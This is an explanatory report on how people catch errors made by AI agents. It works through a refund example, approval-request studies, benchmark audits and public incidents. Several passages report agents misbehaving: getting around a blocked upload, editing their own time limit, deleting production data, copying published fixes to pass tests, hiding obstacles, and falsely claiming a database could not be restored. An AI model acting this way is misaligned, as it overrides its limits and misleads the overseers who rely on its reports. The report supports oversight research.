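A result can reveal an error only if a correct process would have produced a different result in that case. For example, a billing test without a refund can't reveal errors in how an agent handles refunds, and a list without repeated items can't reveal errors in how it handles duplicates. Reviewing more results of the same kind doesn't help, so a manager who wants to know whether an agent handles refunds correctly needs to check a customer with a refund.

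The person also needs an idea, independent of the agent, of what the correct result should be. The participants who caught the billing defect could work out for themselves that a charge and an equal refund come to zero. This is probably why programming skill, but not experience with agents, helped in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

To find an error, even an expert needs to see the result in a form that reveals it. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists who used an agent to analyse their own tissue images. One common step is to draw a boundary around every cell. A biologist can judge these boundaries by laying them over the original image, but the agent mostly returned fixed plots and counts. Four of the ten left the agent and opened the images in a separate viewer, where they could zoom in and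 switch between markers. One of them needed 24 minutes to get a working view after the first attempt failed. The study didn't measure whether the biologists caught errors, but it shows that getting a result into a form they can check can take a lot of work.

The finished product of a long piece of research may contain too little information for people to find the errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an agent's research and asked people to find them. Some reviewers had only the paper and the code, while others also had an "audit agent" that could search the full record of the work and answer questions about it. Reviewers with the audit agent reported findings that matched the planted errors at nine times the rate of the others. They had both more information and an AI to search it, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would have found by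 reading the record themselves.

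## Do blocked actions, failed tests and approval requests expose errors?

A refused request, a failed test or an expired time limit could reveal an agent's error, but the signal usually goes to the agent, and the overseer may never see it.

### What happens after a refusal

If the payment service rejects the $400 refund of a $40 charge, the agent's next action affects what the manager can learn from the final report.

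| The agent's next step | What the customer gets | What the final report might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the amount | $40 | 100 refunds, $4,000, no sign of the slip |
| Gives up on this customer | Nothing | 99 refunds, $3,960, perhaps with a note |
| Pays the other $360 as store credit | $400 in all | 100 refunds, $4,000, and a credit somewhere else |
| Stops and asks | Nothing yet | A question about this customer |

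If the agent corrects the amount, the manager loses little by not hearing about it. The store credit makes the error harder to detect than if there had been no obstacle. A $400 entry would have stood out in the list of refunds, but now the largest refund is $40 and the list looks normal.

Many blocked or failed actions are harmless. *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025) describes a system of agents that analyses climate data. In one task, some of the programs the system wrote couldn't run because of syntax errors, and one attempt exceeded the 120-second limit. The system tried again and eventually produced its output. A user who didn't read the log of these failures could have noticed only that the job took longer. Few users would want an alert for every syntax error.

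Sometimes an agent makes its error while trying to get around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. The failed upload did no damage, but if the user had heard about it first, the agent would have had no reason to look for a workaround.

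Agents don't always mention obstacles that blocked their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model did. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

Developers can decide when a refusal should reach a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such rule. In auto mode, a separate model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. If it blocks one, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way. The program asks a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

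A rule like this exposes some errors more readily than others. Suppose the shop applied it to refusals by the payment service, and the service also rejected refunds for charges outside March. The manager would never hear about the single $400 slip, but would hear about the lapse, because the agent tries to refund 30 charges from April. The alert would come at the third refusal if the refusals were consecutive, or at the twentieth if valid refunds kept interrupting them. The misreading of "billed twice" would still cause no refusals.

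### Constraints, instructions and requests

The shop could try to prevent the $400 refund in three ways. It could set the payment service to refuse any refund larger than the charge. This is a constraint, because the agent can't exceed the limit whatever its model writes. It could give the agent an instruction never to refund more than the customer paid, which the model might not follow. Or it could require an approval request, so that the agent stops before each refund until the manager answers.

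Constraints, instructions and approval requests leave different evidence of an error. If a constraint blocks a payment, the attempt fails and produces an error message in the trace. If the agent was only instructed not to make the payment and disregards the instruction, the payment goes out and its entry looks like any other. An approval request reaches a person, but whether they detect an error depends on how they handle the request.

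Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a database despite an instruction to change nothing. They point out that an agent treats a prohibition in a prompt as just one request to weigh against others.

A single prompt can contain both a rule that software enforces and one that it doesn't. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that designs and runs experiments. Its prompt tells the agent that the surrounding software will terminate any experiment that runs longer than 7,200 seconds. It also tells the agent to run the experiment faithfully, and warns against the common error of writing code that fakes a procedure the agent doesn't know how to implement. The software will stop an experiment that runs too long whether or not the agent has read the prompt, but nothing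 stops a fake procedure, which may well finish sooner than a real one.

People can also mistake something the agent can change for a constraint. This seems to have happened with Sakana AI's research system, which tried to extend its own time limit. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the system had only minimal sandboxing (isolation of the code an agent runs from the rest of the computer). In another run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone had to intervene by hand. Sakana AI suggests sandboxing as a remedy.

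It isn't clear that anybody had told the system to leave the time limit alone, so the edit may have been an ordinary attempt to get the experiment to finish. The reason for the edit hardly matters for detection. The researchers wanted a slow experiment to stop, which would have shown them that the code was inefficient. If an agent can change the limit, a slow experiment may look like one that finished normally.

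An approval requirement that applies to people can also fail to cover an agent. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that the agent deleted and recreated the environment, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Such a change normally required a second person's approval, but the company treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it, with the same permissions, and no second approval was needed.

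Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to a user misconfiguring access controls, and says it could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region, and that no customers enquired about it. Afterwards Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Under either account, nobody apart from the engineer had to look at the change before it took effect. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, so even a product with approval requests may be running without anyone answering them.

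Wang and colleagues use this case to argue that an approval step can fail in the same ways as any other form of human involvement. The agent may skip the step, the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, or the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to be checked. Even if the request reaches someone, they may approve it without looking at it.

### How often people approve

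An approval request requires the manager to make a decision, but not to compare the proposed action with the records. If the screen shows "Refund $40 to customer 1182?", the manager can press "approve" without opening the order. Even a manager who reads every word will miss the April refunds if the request doesn't give the date of the charge. To catch the two-item refunds, they would also have to look up whether both charges belong to the same order.

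Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of the tool's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many people approve requests by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are careful. In the earlier example of 100 refunds, the reviewer who compared each one with its order approved 92, because most were sound. If fewer than 3% of an agent's commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%. To tell careful approval from careless approval, someone has to plant commands that a careful reviewer would reject.

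Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked with the agent on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

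The article doesn't give the testers' false-alarm rate, but users reject about 3% of permission requests in real work. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, and 1 command in 100 were dangerous, about 0.9 in 100 of the commands they approved would still be dangerous. Their approval would barely lower the chance that a command was dangerous, although their rare rejections would be worth taking seriously.

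Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands that the check let through, so using both would have stopped 943 and missed 110.

The size of this gap is uncertain. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most permission requests in its own product with the automated check. Its evidence from real use also favors the automated check but is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who choose different modes may do different work.

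Frequent permission requests also lead people to disable some or all of them. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. When a command runs without a request, users have no chance to catch an error at the approval step.

### What a browser game can show

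In August 2026, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reported the results of a game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Some commands are routine, and others are harmful, such as deleting files or sending secret keys to a stranger. Players missed about a third of the threats on average, across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions.

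Players missed one in three threats, a far better result than that of Anthropic's testers, who missed 86% of dangerous commands. The game told players to expect threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. The testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and didn't know it was being studied. The commands and the people also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the warning. The game's miss rate is not a good estimate of what developers miss at work, where threats are rare and unannounced. The game's author also cautions that threats were more common in the game than they are at work.

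Players also caught some threats by rejecting too many commands. They caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but in only 20.8% of cases did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Even a perfect score is weak evidence of an individual's skill, because players made about ten decisions per run and so faced only three or four threats. Someone with a two-in-three chance of catching each threat would catch three out of three about 30% of the time.

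The game is more useful for comparing commands, because they all appeared under the same artificial conditions. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that read private files outside the task. The command they missed most often, in 65% of cases, ran a script with a harmless-sounding name. The agent's log, just above the request, showed that the script would send data to an outside address, so the evidence was on the screen, as it was for the silent defects that people failed to recognise.

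Some decisions were hard because the right answer depended on how the computer was set up, which the request didn't show. More careful reading would not have settled these cases. For example, 46% of players approved a command to display a settings file in which some developers keep secret keys and others keep nothing sensitive. Players also blocked a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time.

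The evidence on fatigue is less convincing. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that introduced the game, says that fatigue set in within the 60-second session. In the detailed results, players improved over the first few commands and then got worse towards the end, but according to the later report, they may have been rushing as time ran out. Anthropic's finding that testers did worse after 50 requests is better evidence, because it comes from longer sessions with a task to do.

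### When an approval request can help

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must reflect a change of mind or a difference of taste, so 39% is not an error rate, but it shows that people will use an approval request to object. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can compare a plan with what they wanted.

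Passi and Singh argue for deliberate friction, meaning points where a person can inspect, contest or halt the agent's work before a small divergence becomes serious. They acknowledge that an agent loses much of its value if somebody must review every action. The difficulty is deciding where to add friction. Partnership on AI says controls should be strongest where the stakes are high, where nobody can undo the action, and where the agent has a lot of freedom in selecting tools and making plans.

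In the refund run, the obvious place to ask for approval is just before the first payment. The agent can list the customers, work out the amounts and prepare every refund without moving any money. It could then ask once: "Refund 150 customers a total of $6,000, for charges dated 1 to 31 March?" A manager who expected about 100 customers would have a reason to stop while they can still cancel everything. If the agent asked for approval of each $40 refund separately, every request would look reasonable.

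One question at the start wouldn't catch a slip or lapse that happens later. To catch those, the shop could add an approval request that appears only when a refund differs from the charge, and that shows both amounts: "The customer paid $40. Refund $400?" Showing both amounts does part of the comparison for the manager. The request would also appear rarely, perhaps once in the whole run, so the manager wouldn't have spent the previous hour pressing "approve".

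Making approval requests rare is probably not enough if they lack specific detail. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many requests. None of these published experiments varied how often requests appear, what they contain and where they come in a task, so the benefit of rare, specific requests is still a reasonable inference from the plan data and from how people generally detect errors. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it changes important live systems, despite its poor results for manual approval.

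### What a passed test establishes

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. When a test fails during a run, the agent usually sees the failure first and tries again, as it does after a refusal. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the system failed to carry out five of 12 research ideas because it couldn't fix its coding errors, and that it often cycled through flawed versions of the same program. These failures were visible because there was no experiment to report.

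The other seven produced code that ran, which is even weaker evidence of correctness than a passed test. In one experiment, the system was supposed to compare four values of a setting, from 2 to 5, but it kept the setting at 2 throughout, which made the results invalid. The code still ran because 2 was an acceptable value.

The automatic steps that publish software can all succeed in this limited sense. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in code written by an agent from Lovable, whose product builds applications for users. The code was meant to control who could get into an application, but its logic was reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No step in building or publishing caught the flaw, and more than 170 applications went out with it. One exposed 18,697 user records. A test that tried to enter once with permission and once without would have failed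 both times.

A passed test therefore shows that the code gave the expected result for the inputs someone chose. In the refund example, the shop could run four tests on the finished list, and the table shows which of the three errors each test would reveal.

| Test | One $400 slip | April refunds | Two-item refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refunds add up to the reported total | Passes | Passes | Passes |
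| No refund is larger than its charge | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Every refunded charge is from March | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Every refunded charge duplicates another for the same order | Passes | Passes | Fails |

If there were only the first three tests, the two-item refunds would pass. An agent that has misread "billed twice" is unlikely to write the fourth test, because it treats any second charge in March as grounds for a refund. It might instead test that every customer on the list has two March charges, and the list would pass. An agent's tests of its own work can catch its slips and lapses, but they tend to be based on the same mistakes.

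A test's expected result can also be wrong, as it was in many of the assertions that programmers accepted in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. An overseer who reads "all tests passed" in a report is also assuming that the agent ran the tests and didn't remove or weaken any of them. Both assumptions have proved false in real coding sessions. The overseer can check them by running the original tests on the finished work, from a copy that the agent couldn't edit. If the tests pass, the work is free of the errors they can reveal, but it may contain others.

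## How much detection depends on chance?

People can still find an error that every planned test missed, perhaps because a bookkeeper notices an odd amount or a customer complains. An overseer who relies on such discoveries needs to know how many of them happened by chance.

### Four routes to a discovery

Suppose the agent in the refund run paid one customer $400 instead of $40. The shop could find out in any of these ways.

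| Route | In the refund run | Fixed beforehand? | Aimed at this class of error? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed check | Staff compare every refund with its charge, as the shop's procedure requires | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incidental detection | A bookkeeper preparing the tax return notices the amount | Usually | No | Yes |
| Chance detection | The manager scrolls through the refunds while waiting for a call | No | Sometimes | No |
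| Harm or an outsider | The shop's account runs short, or the customer writes in | No | No | Sometimes |

An error belongs in the last row if its damage revealed it without anyone examining the work, or if somebody outside the organisation found it. Any other error was caught by a designed check if the check met three conditions: somebody had fixed it in advance so that it would take place whatever the result looked like, it included a comparison that would expose this class of error, and it would have gone ahead even if nobody had felt like looking. The detection was incidental if the activity would have happened anyway but wasn't aimed at the error. It was chance if the activity might easily not have happened, even if the person knew exactly what to look for.

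The answers should come from what people wrote down before the discovery, because afterwards they can describe almost any glance at the work as a review. The class of error also has to be fairly narrow, because even the manager's scrolling was aimed at "anything wrong with the refunds". A class such as "refunds larger than the charge" separates the staff who compared the amounts from the bookkeeper who was adding up tax.

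### Hard cases

A regular audit can find something nobody was looking for. The software company Superconductor tests coding agents by asking them to redo past changes to its own software without seeing the original solutions. One regular audit found a solution that looked suspiciously close to the original. The agent's work log showed that it had searched the project's history, found the original change and copied it.

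The audit was regular, so it would have happened anyway, but it may not have been meant to catch copying. It was a designed check if the auditors compared every solution with the original for that purpose, but the detection was incidental if they were judging code quality and somebody happened to recognise the code. In that case, the same audit could become a designed check the next time, once the auditors knew to look for copying.

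When experts explore an agent's work freely, whether they find an error depends partly on skill. The biologists who discovered that an agent had used a single fly to represent a group needed to know how the analysis should have been done. But skill affects only whether people notice an error once they look, so the chance of detection is the chance that they look multiplied by the chance that they then notice.

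An expert who would recognise an error 90% of the time but happens to open only one run in ten will find it 9% of the time. A weaker reviewer who would recognise it half the time but has to open every run will find it 50% of the time. Free exploration therefore counts as chance detection if nobody had set aside time for it, however skilled the explorer. If the expert explores every result before using it, anything they find is an incidental detection.

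If the manager's procedure is to compare ten randomly chosen refunds out of the 100 with their orders, the sample will usually miss the $400 refund. It is still a designed check, because the manager knows the odds of catching it in advance and can improve them by checking more refunds, whereas nobody knows the odds that a manager waiting for a call will scroll as far as the right entry.

### What incident records leave out

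Sorting a large collection of incidents by route could show how common each one is. Wang and colleagues built their collection of 695 from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 of these because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

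They screened a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents.

Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents and grouped the descriptions. After more than 16 rounds of revision, the team settled on 12 kinds of failure, several of which can occur in one incident. One kind, "failure goes undetected", means that nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people. It occurred in 152 incidents, or 22%. A person was involved at each step in 114 of these, and the agent worked more independently in the other 38.

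The category's name is slightly misleading, since somebody eventually detected all 152 errors, or the databases wouldn't list them. It counts errors that people found late, which can happen through a planned audit as well as by luck. A check didn't necessarily catch the errors in the other 543 incidents either, because many of those involve an agent doing something conspicuous, such as deleting files, that people could notice without one.

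Wang and colleagues list several facts that the databases don't record, including how independently the agent was working, whether there was an approval step and whether anyone could undo the result. The list doesn't include how people discovered the error, and the researchers didn't record that themselves. Anyone who wanted to sort the incidents by how they were discovered would have to go back to the original news reports, which might not include this information. Alexander had the same problem with aviation reports and excluded many that lacked it.

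### How the Replit deletion came to light

Replit's coding agent deleted a database in July 2025 while Jason Lemkin was building an application with the agent. The incident is unusually well documented because Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, posted about it as it happened. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to the eighth day, when Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up faults with fake data and false reports.

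According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day and then asked the agent about it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he wonders whether Replit deleted the database "between my last session and now", so he probably noticed the loss when he came back to work. Wang and colleagues write that the agent reported itself, but Fortune (2025) also describes its admission as an answer to a question.

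So the damage itself revealed the error. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, which is hard to overlook. Lemkin might have taken longer to notice if the agent had replaced the records with plausible fake ones. The agent could have done this, since he also reported that it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Lemkin found a second error when he restored the database after the agent had told him he couldn't. SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged what the agent told him. No procedure required him to test the claim, so this seems to be chance detection. If he had given up, he might never have learned that the claim was false.

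### How the invented references came to light

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The department published the report in July 2025. In early August Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, was reading it and didn't recognise any of the book titles in it. *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025) describes how Rudge knocked on colleagues' doors to ask whether they had written the works the report credited to them.

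One book stood out because the report attributed it to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, but its title lay outside her field. Rudge said he knew at once that either an AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He then found more, and Accounting Times reports a total of over a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues.

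Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows that a journalist sent the department a list of the suspect references on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the final report. The list included a nonexistent book that the report cited on five pages. A deputy secretary forwarded the list to Deloitte that afternoon and asked for an answer by the end of the day. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report, which also corrected errors in the summary of a court case.

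Deloitte said staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. This is at most a borderline example of an agent's error, because the AI seems to have done small tasks for people writing a report. Wang and colleagues count it as a case in which a person was involved at each step.

For Deloitte and the department, this was discovery by an outsider. For Rudge, it was closer to incidental detection, if he would have read a report on welfare law anyway. Luck still played a part, because one of the invented books was attributed to someone whose work he knew. He might have missed an equally false reference to a scholar in another country. Finding the first gave him a reason to check the others, so the later discoveries depended much less on luck.

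People discovered several of Wang and colleagues' other cases through their effects. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a person's computer, was tidying a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. A support agent at the software company Cursor told customers that a login fault was due to a company policy that didn't exist, and they complained in public.

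In another case, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start to delete her emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and it had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer. Unless she had planned to watch it the whole time, she noticed the error early enough to save the rest of her inbox only by chance.

### Flaws that people found in agents' transcripts

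Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a method for scoring the results. A flaw in a benchmark is a person's error, but it can hide an agent's errors by giving full marks to faulty or copied work. Researchers often can't detect this from the scores alone, so they have started to examine the traces of these tests, which they call transcripts.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes 21,730 agent runs that Kapoor and colleagues collected on nine benchmarks. Using Docent, a tool for analysing transcripts, they discovered that an agent for the benchmark τ-bench had a data leak, which gave it access to information it shouldn't have had. They also found flaws in the prompts for another benchmark, AssistantBench. They were sorting the transcripts into six kinds of problem, such as failures to use tools correctly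 or follow instructions. If leaks weren't among the problems they set out to find, they found this one incidentally.

A later project, BenchGuard, measured how much transcripts help an automated auditor find flaws in benchmarks. On a scientific benchmark, the auditor found 83.3% of the known flaws without full transcripts and 91.7% with them. Those percentages match 10 and 11 flaws out of 12, so the gain may have been a single flaw. On a second benchmark, where the auditor had only summaries of the transcripts, the results were inconsistent.

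Reading transcripts can also turn up a fault that nobody thought to look for. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers had an AI model read failed runs in full and record on a form where each error entered. In a pilot with 20 runs, the model reported some runs that didn't fit the form, including ones in which a crash coincided with a made-up answer. After this incidental discovery, the researchers added a field for such cases and deliberately searched the text of all 184 runs in one collection. They found that in 26 of the 58 runs by one system, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

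Other researchers knew from the start what they were looking for. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports 219 distinct flaws from an audit for weaknesses that agents could exploit to score well without doing the task. Cursor audited test runs in which a model was supposed to fix software bugs. In 57% of the runs, the model had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word.

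METR (2026) checked whether software maintainers would accept agents' fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected fixes may have been correct, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback.

The table sorts 12 cases by route. The cases are illustrations, not a sample, so the number of rows for each route does not indicate how common that route is.

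| Case | How it came to light | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaws in benchmarks | Researchers audited the benchmarks for them | Designed check |
| Fixes copied from the web | A company audited test runs for cheating | Designed check |
| Fixes that passed tests but weren't acceptable | Maintainers reviewed them for a study | Designed check |
| Solution copied from a project's history | It looked familiar during a regular audit | Incidental, unless the audit was meant to catch copying |
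| Final answers that no agent had written | They didn't fit a form for recording other errors | Incidental detection |
| False claim that a database was beyond recovery | The user tried to restore it anyway | Chance detection |
| Deletion of emails | The user saw it happening | Chance, unless she had planned to watch |
| Assumption about where a family lived | A participant in the aquarium task was watching at the right moment | Chance detection |
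| Deletion of Lemkin's database | The data was missing | Harm |
| Deletion of family photographs | The folder disappeared | Harm |
| Support policy that didn't exist | Customers complained | Harm or an outsider |
| Invented references in Deloitte's report | An academic recognised a colleague's name | Outsider |

### Why nobody knows the share of chance

No published study seems to directly measure what share of agents' errors people find by chance. Researchers who plant errors tell participants to examine the work, so their experiments can't show how often anyone would have happened to look. Alexander's study of aviation reports comes closer. Of 120 errors that crew members caught, they found 37 through routine checks and 18 through checks prompted by suspicion. But Alexander had no category for errors found by luck, and the errors were the pilots' own.

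It is hard to measure how much detection depends on chance, partly because nobody can count the errors that everyone missed. Suppose a shop knows of 16 errors in a month of an agent's work, and people found four of them by chance. Chance accounts for a quarter of the discoveries. If four more errors remain hidden, people found a fifth of all the errors by chance, and if 24 do, a tenth.

Some of the errors people find are also more likely than others to become public. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports the loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports the loss of a year of lecture notes. Journalists have little reason to write about an error that a routine check caught before it did any damage. Wang and colleagues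 acknowledge that failures caught inside organisations rarely appear in their databases.

This kind of selection could make a less common route of detection look like the more common one. For example, planned checks might catch 100 errors while another ten come to light through harm. If one in 100 of the planned catches becomes public, but half of the harmful errors do, the public record will contain one planned catch and five cases of harm. Harm would then appear to reveal 83% of errors, even though planned checks caught 91%.

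Published audits can bias the count the other way, toward deliberate checks, because researchers who look for flaws have every reason to report them. The result also depends on whether one counts investigations or individual flaws. The audit of benchmarks adds one discovery by a designed check under the first method and 219 under the second. Similarly, Rudge's reading could count as one discovery or more than a dozen.

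Even a complete log of discoveries wouldn't fully show how much an organisation depends on chance. A manager who finds the $400 refund by chance on Monday may have found it only a day before a planned check would have. To find out how often this happens, the shop could ask people to record their chance discoveries privately and wait to see whether the planned checks find the same errors. This would be acceptable only for errors that do no harm in the meantime.

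### Estimating how many errors everyone missed

Capture and recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the number of errors that nobody found. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. For errors, two people review the same work separately and compare their lists.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests the first reviewer finds about 60% of errors. If those 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

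| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | about 4 | about 8 |
| Total | 10 | about 10 | about 20 |

The reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so about four remain. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. The estimated total would have been 17 if the lists had shared seven errors and 24 if they had shared five.

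The calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that an error one reviewer found is no easier or harder for the other to find than any other error. This assumption often fails because some errors are easier for everyone to find, as the billing defect was in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. When both reviewers find the same easy errors, their lists overlap more than they would if the reviewers were independent, and the estimate is too low.

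The shortfall can be large. For example, there might be 40 errors, 10 obvious and 30 silent. Each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the silent ones, so each finds 12. On average, about eight errors will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 17, which suggests that the reviewers missed one or two errors when they actually missed about 24.

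The estimate will also tend to be too low if the reviewers talk to each other or rely on the same explanation from the agent. If both accept the agent's reading of "billed twice", neither will report the two-item refunds, and their lists will contain no evidence of those errors.

The estimate is too high if the reviewers look in different places. If one mainly reads the plan and the other mainly checks individual payments, they may find 12 and 10 errors but share only two, and the formula gives 60. If they share none, the formula gives no answer. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because one reported by a single reviewer raises that reviewer's count but not the overlap. Someone should therefore confirm the errors before the calculation.

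The same method gives a rough estimate of how many incidents the public databases miss. Wang and colleagues compared incidents whose titles contained the word "agent", 20 in one database and 16 in the other, and found six in both. The formula gives a total of about 53 incidents. The two databases listed 30 between them, so about 23 would be missing from both.

This estimate may be too low, because both databases draw on news reports and a widely reported incident is likely to appear in each. It may also be too high, because the same incident can have a different title in each database. The AI Incident Database calls the Replit case the work of an "agent", while AIAAIC's title refers to an "AI coding assistant", so comparing titles could fail to match the two entries. Either way, the estimate covers only incidents that could have reached the databases, so it leaves out errors that an organisation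 caught but did not disclose and errors that nobody noticed.

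## Which planned checks would find more errors?

Someone who delegates a job to an agent often doesn't have an expectation to compare the result with, a standard other than the agent's own plan, or much reason to keep looking once most of the work turns out to be sound. A planned check can supply any of these, but it takes somebody's time.

### Writing down the expected result

Outcome-based detection requires an expectation to compare the result with. The manager in the refund example can restore this kind of detection by writing down what they expect before opening the agent's report. The note should cover every figure that an error might change, such as 90 to 110 refunds, none above $120, and all for charges in March. It should also say how large a difference would make the manager investigate, because it's easy to explain away a surprising total after seeing it.

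People can become less reliant on AI advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it (Jain, Bridgers et al., *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). But two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) suggest that a first guess isn't enough by itself.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 hard questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they made a guess, read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. After their research they were more confident in its answer, even when it was wrong. They got about 74% of the questions right, and would have got 75% by accepting every answer from the model. Some participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and they showed the same bias.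 Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not its conclusion followed from those claims.

Everyone in the experiment made a first guess, so the results don't show how people would have done without one. Most people also had little to base their guess on. In the first experiment, which used similar questions, 55% of first guesses were right, compared with 50% expected by chance.

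People with relevant experience seem to do better. In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee asked 12 people with teaching experience to score videos before seeing an AI's scores, then rate how far they agreed with each AI score. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones. Given one planted score and one sound score, participants would agree less with the planted one about 77% of the time. This experiment also lacked a comparison group that saw the AI's scores without scoring the videos first.

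An overseer with no basis for an estimate can get one by doing part of the job by hand. If the manager checks 200 of the 2,000 March orders at random and finds 10 double charges, the whole month probably has about 100, though it could have anywhere from 50 to 180. At $40 each, the refunds should total between $2,000 and $7,200. The manager could then tell that a total of $9,000 is too high, but could miss 50 unnecessary refunds, which would add only $2,000.

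### Tests that start from what could go wrong

Most people who missed silent defects in the coding experiment had run extra checks, but none that could have revealed the defects they missed. The manager can avoid this by taking each condition in the instruction, asking how the agent could get it wrong, and finding a customer whom that error would affect.

| Condition | What could go wrong | Customer to check | Correct result |
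|---|---|---|---|
| The charge is from March | The agent uses the date the payment cleared | Charged twice on 31 March, cleared on 1 April | One refund |
| The shop charged too often | The agent refunds only one extra charge per order | Charged three times for one order | Two refunds |
| The shop still owes the money | The agent ignores earlier refunds | Already refunded by customer service | No refund |

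The manager should fill in the last column before looking at what the agent did. If no real customer fits, they can make one up and run the agent on a copy of the records. Whoever does this needs to know the shop's rules and may have to settle questions nobody had considered, such as which date counts.

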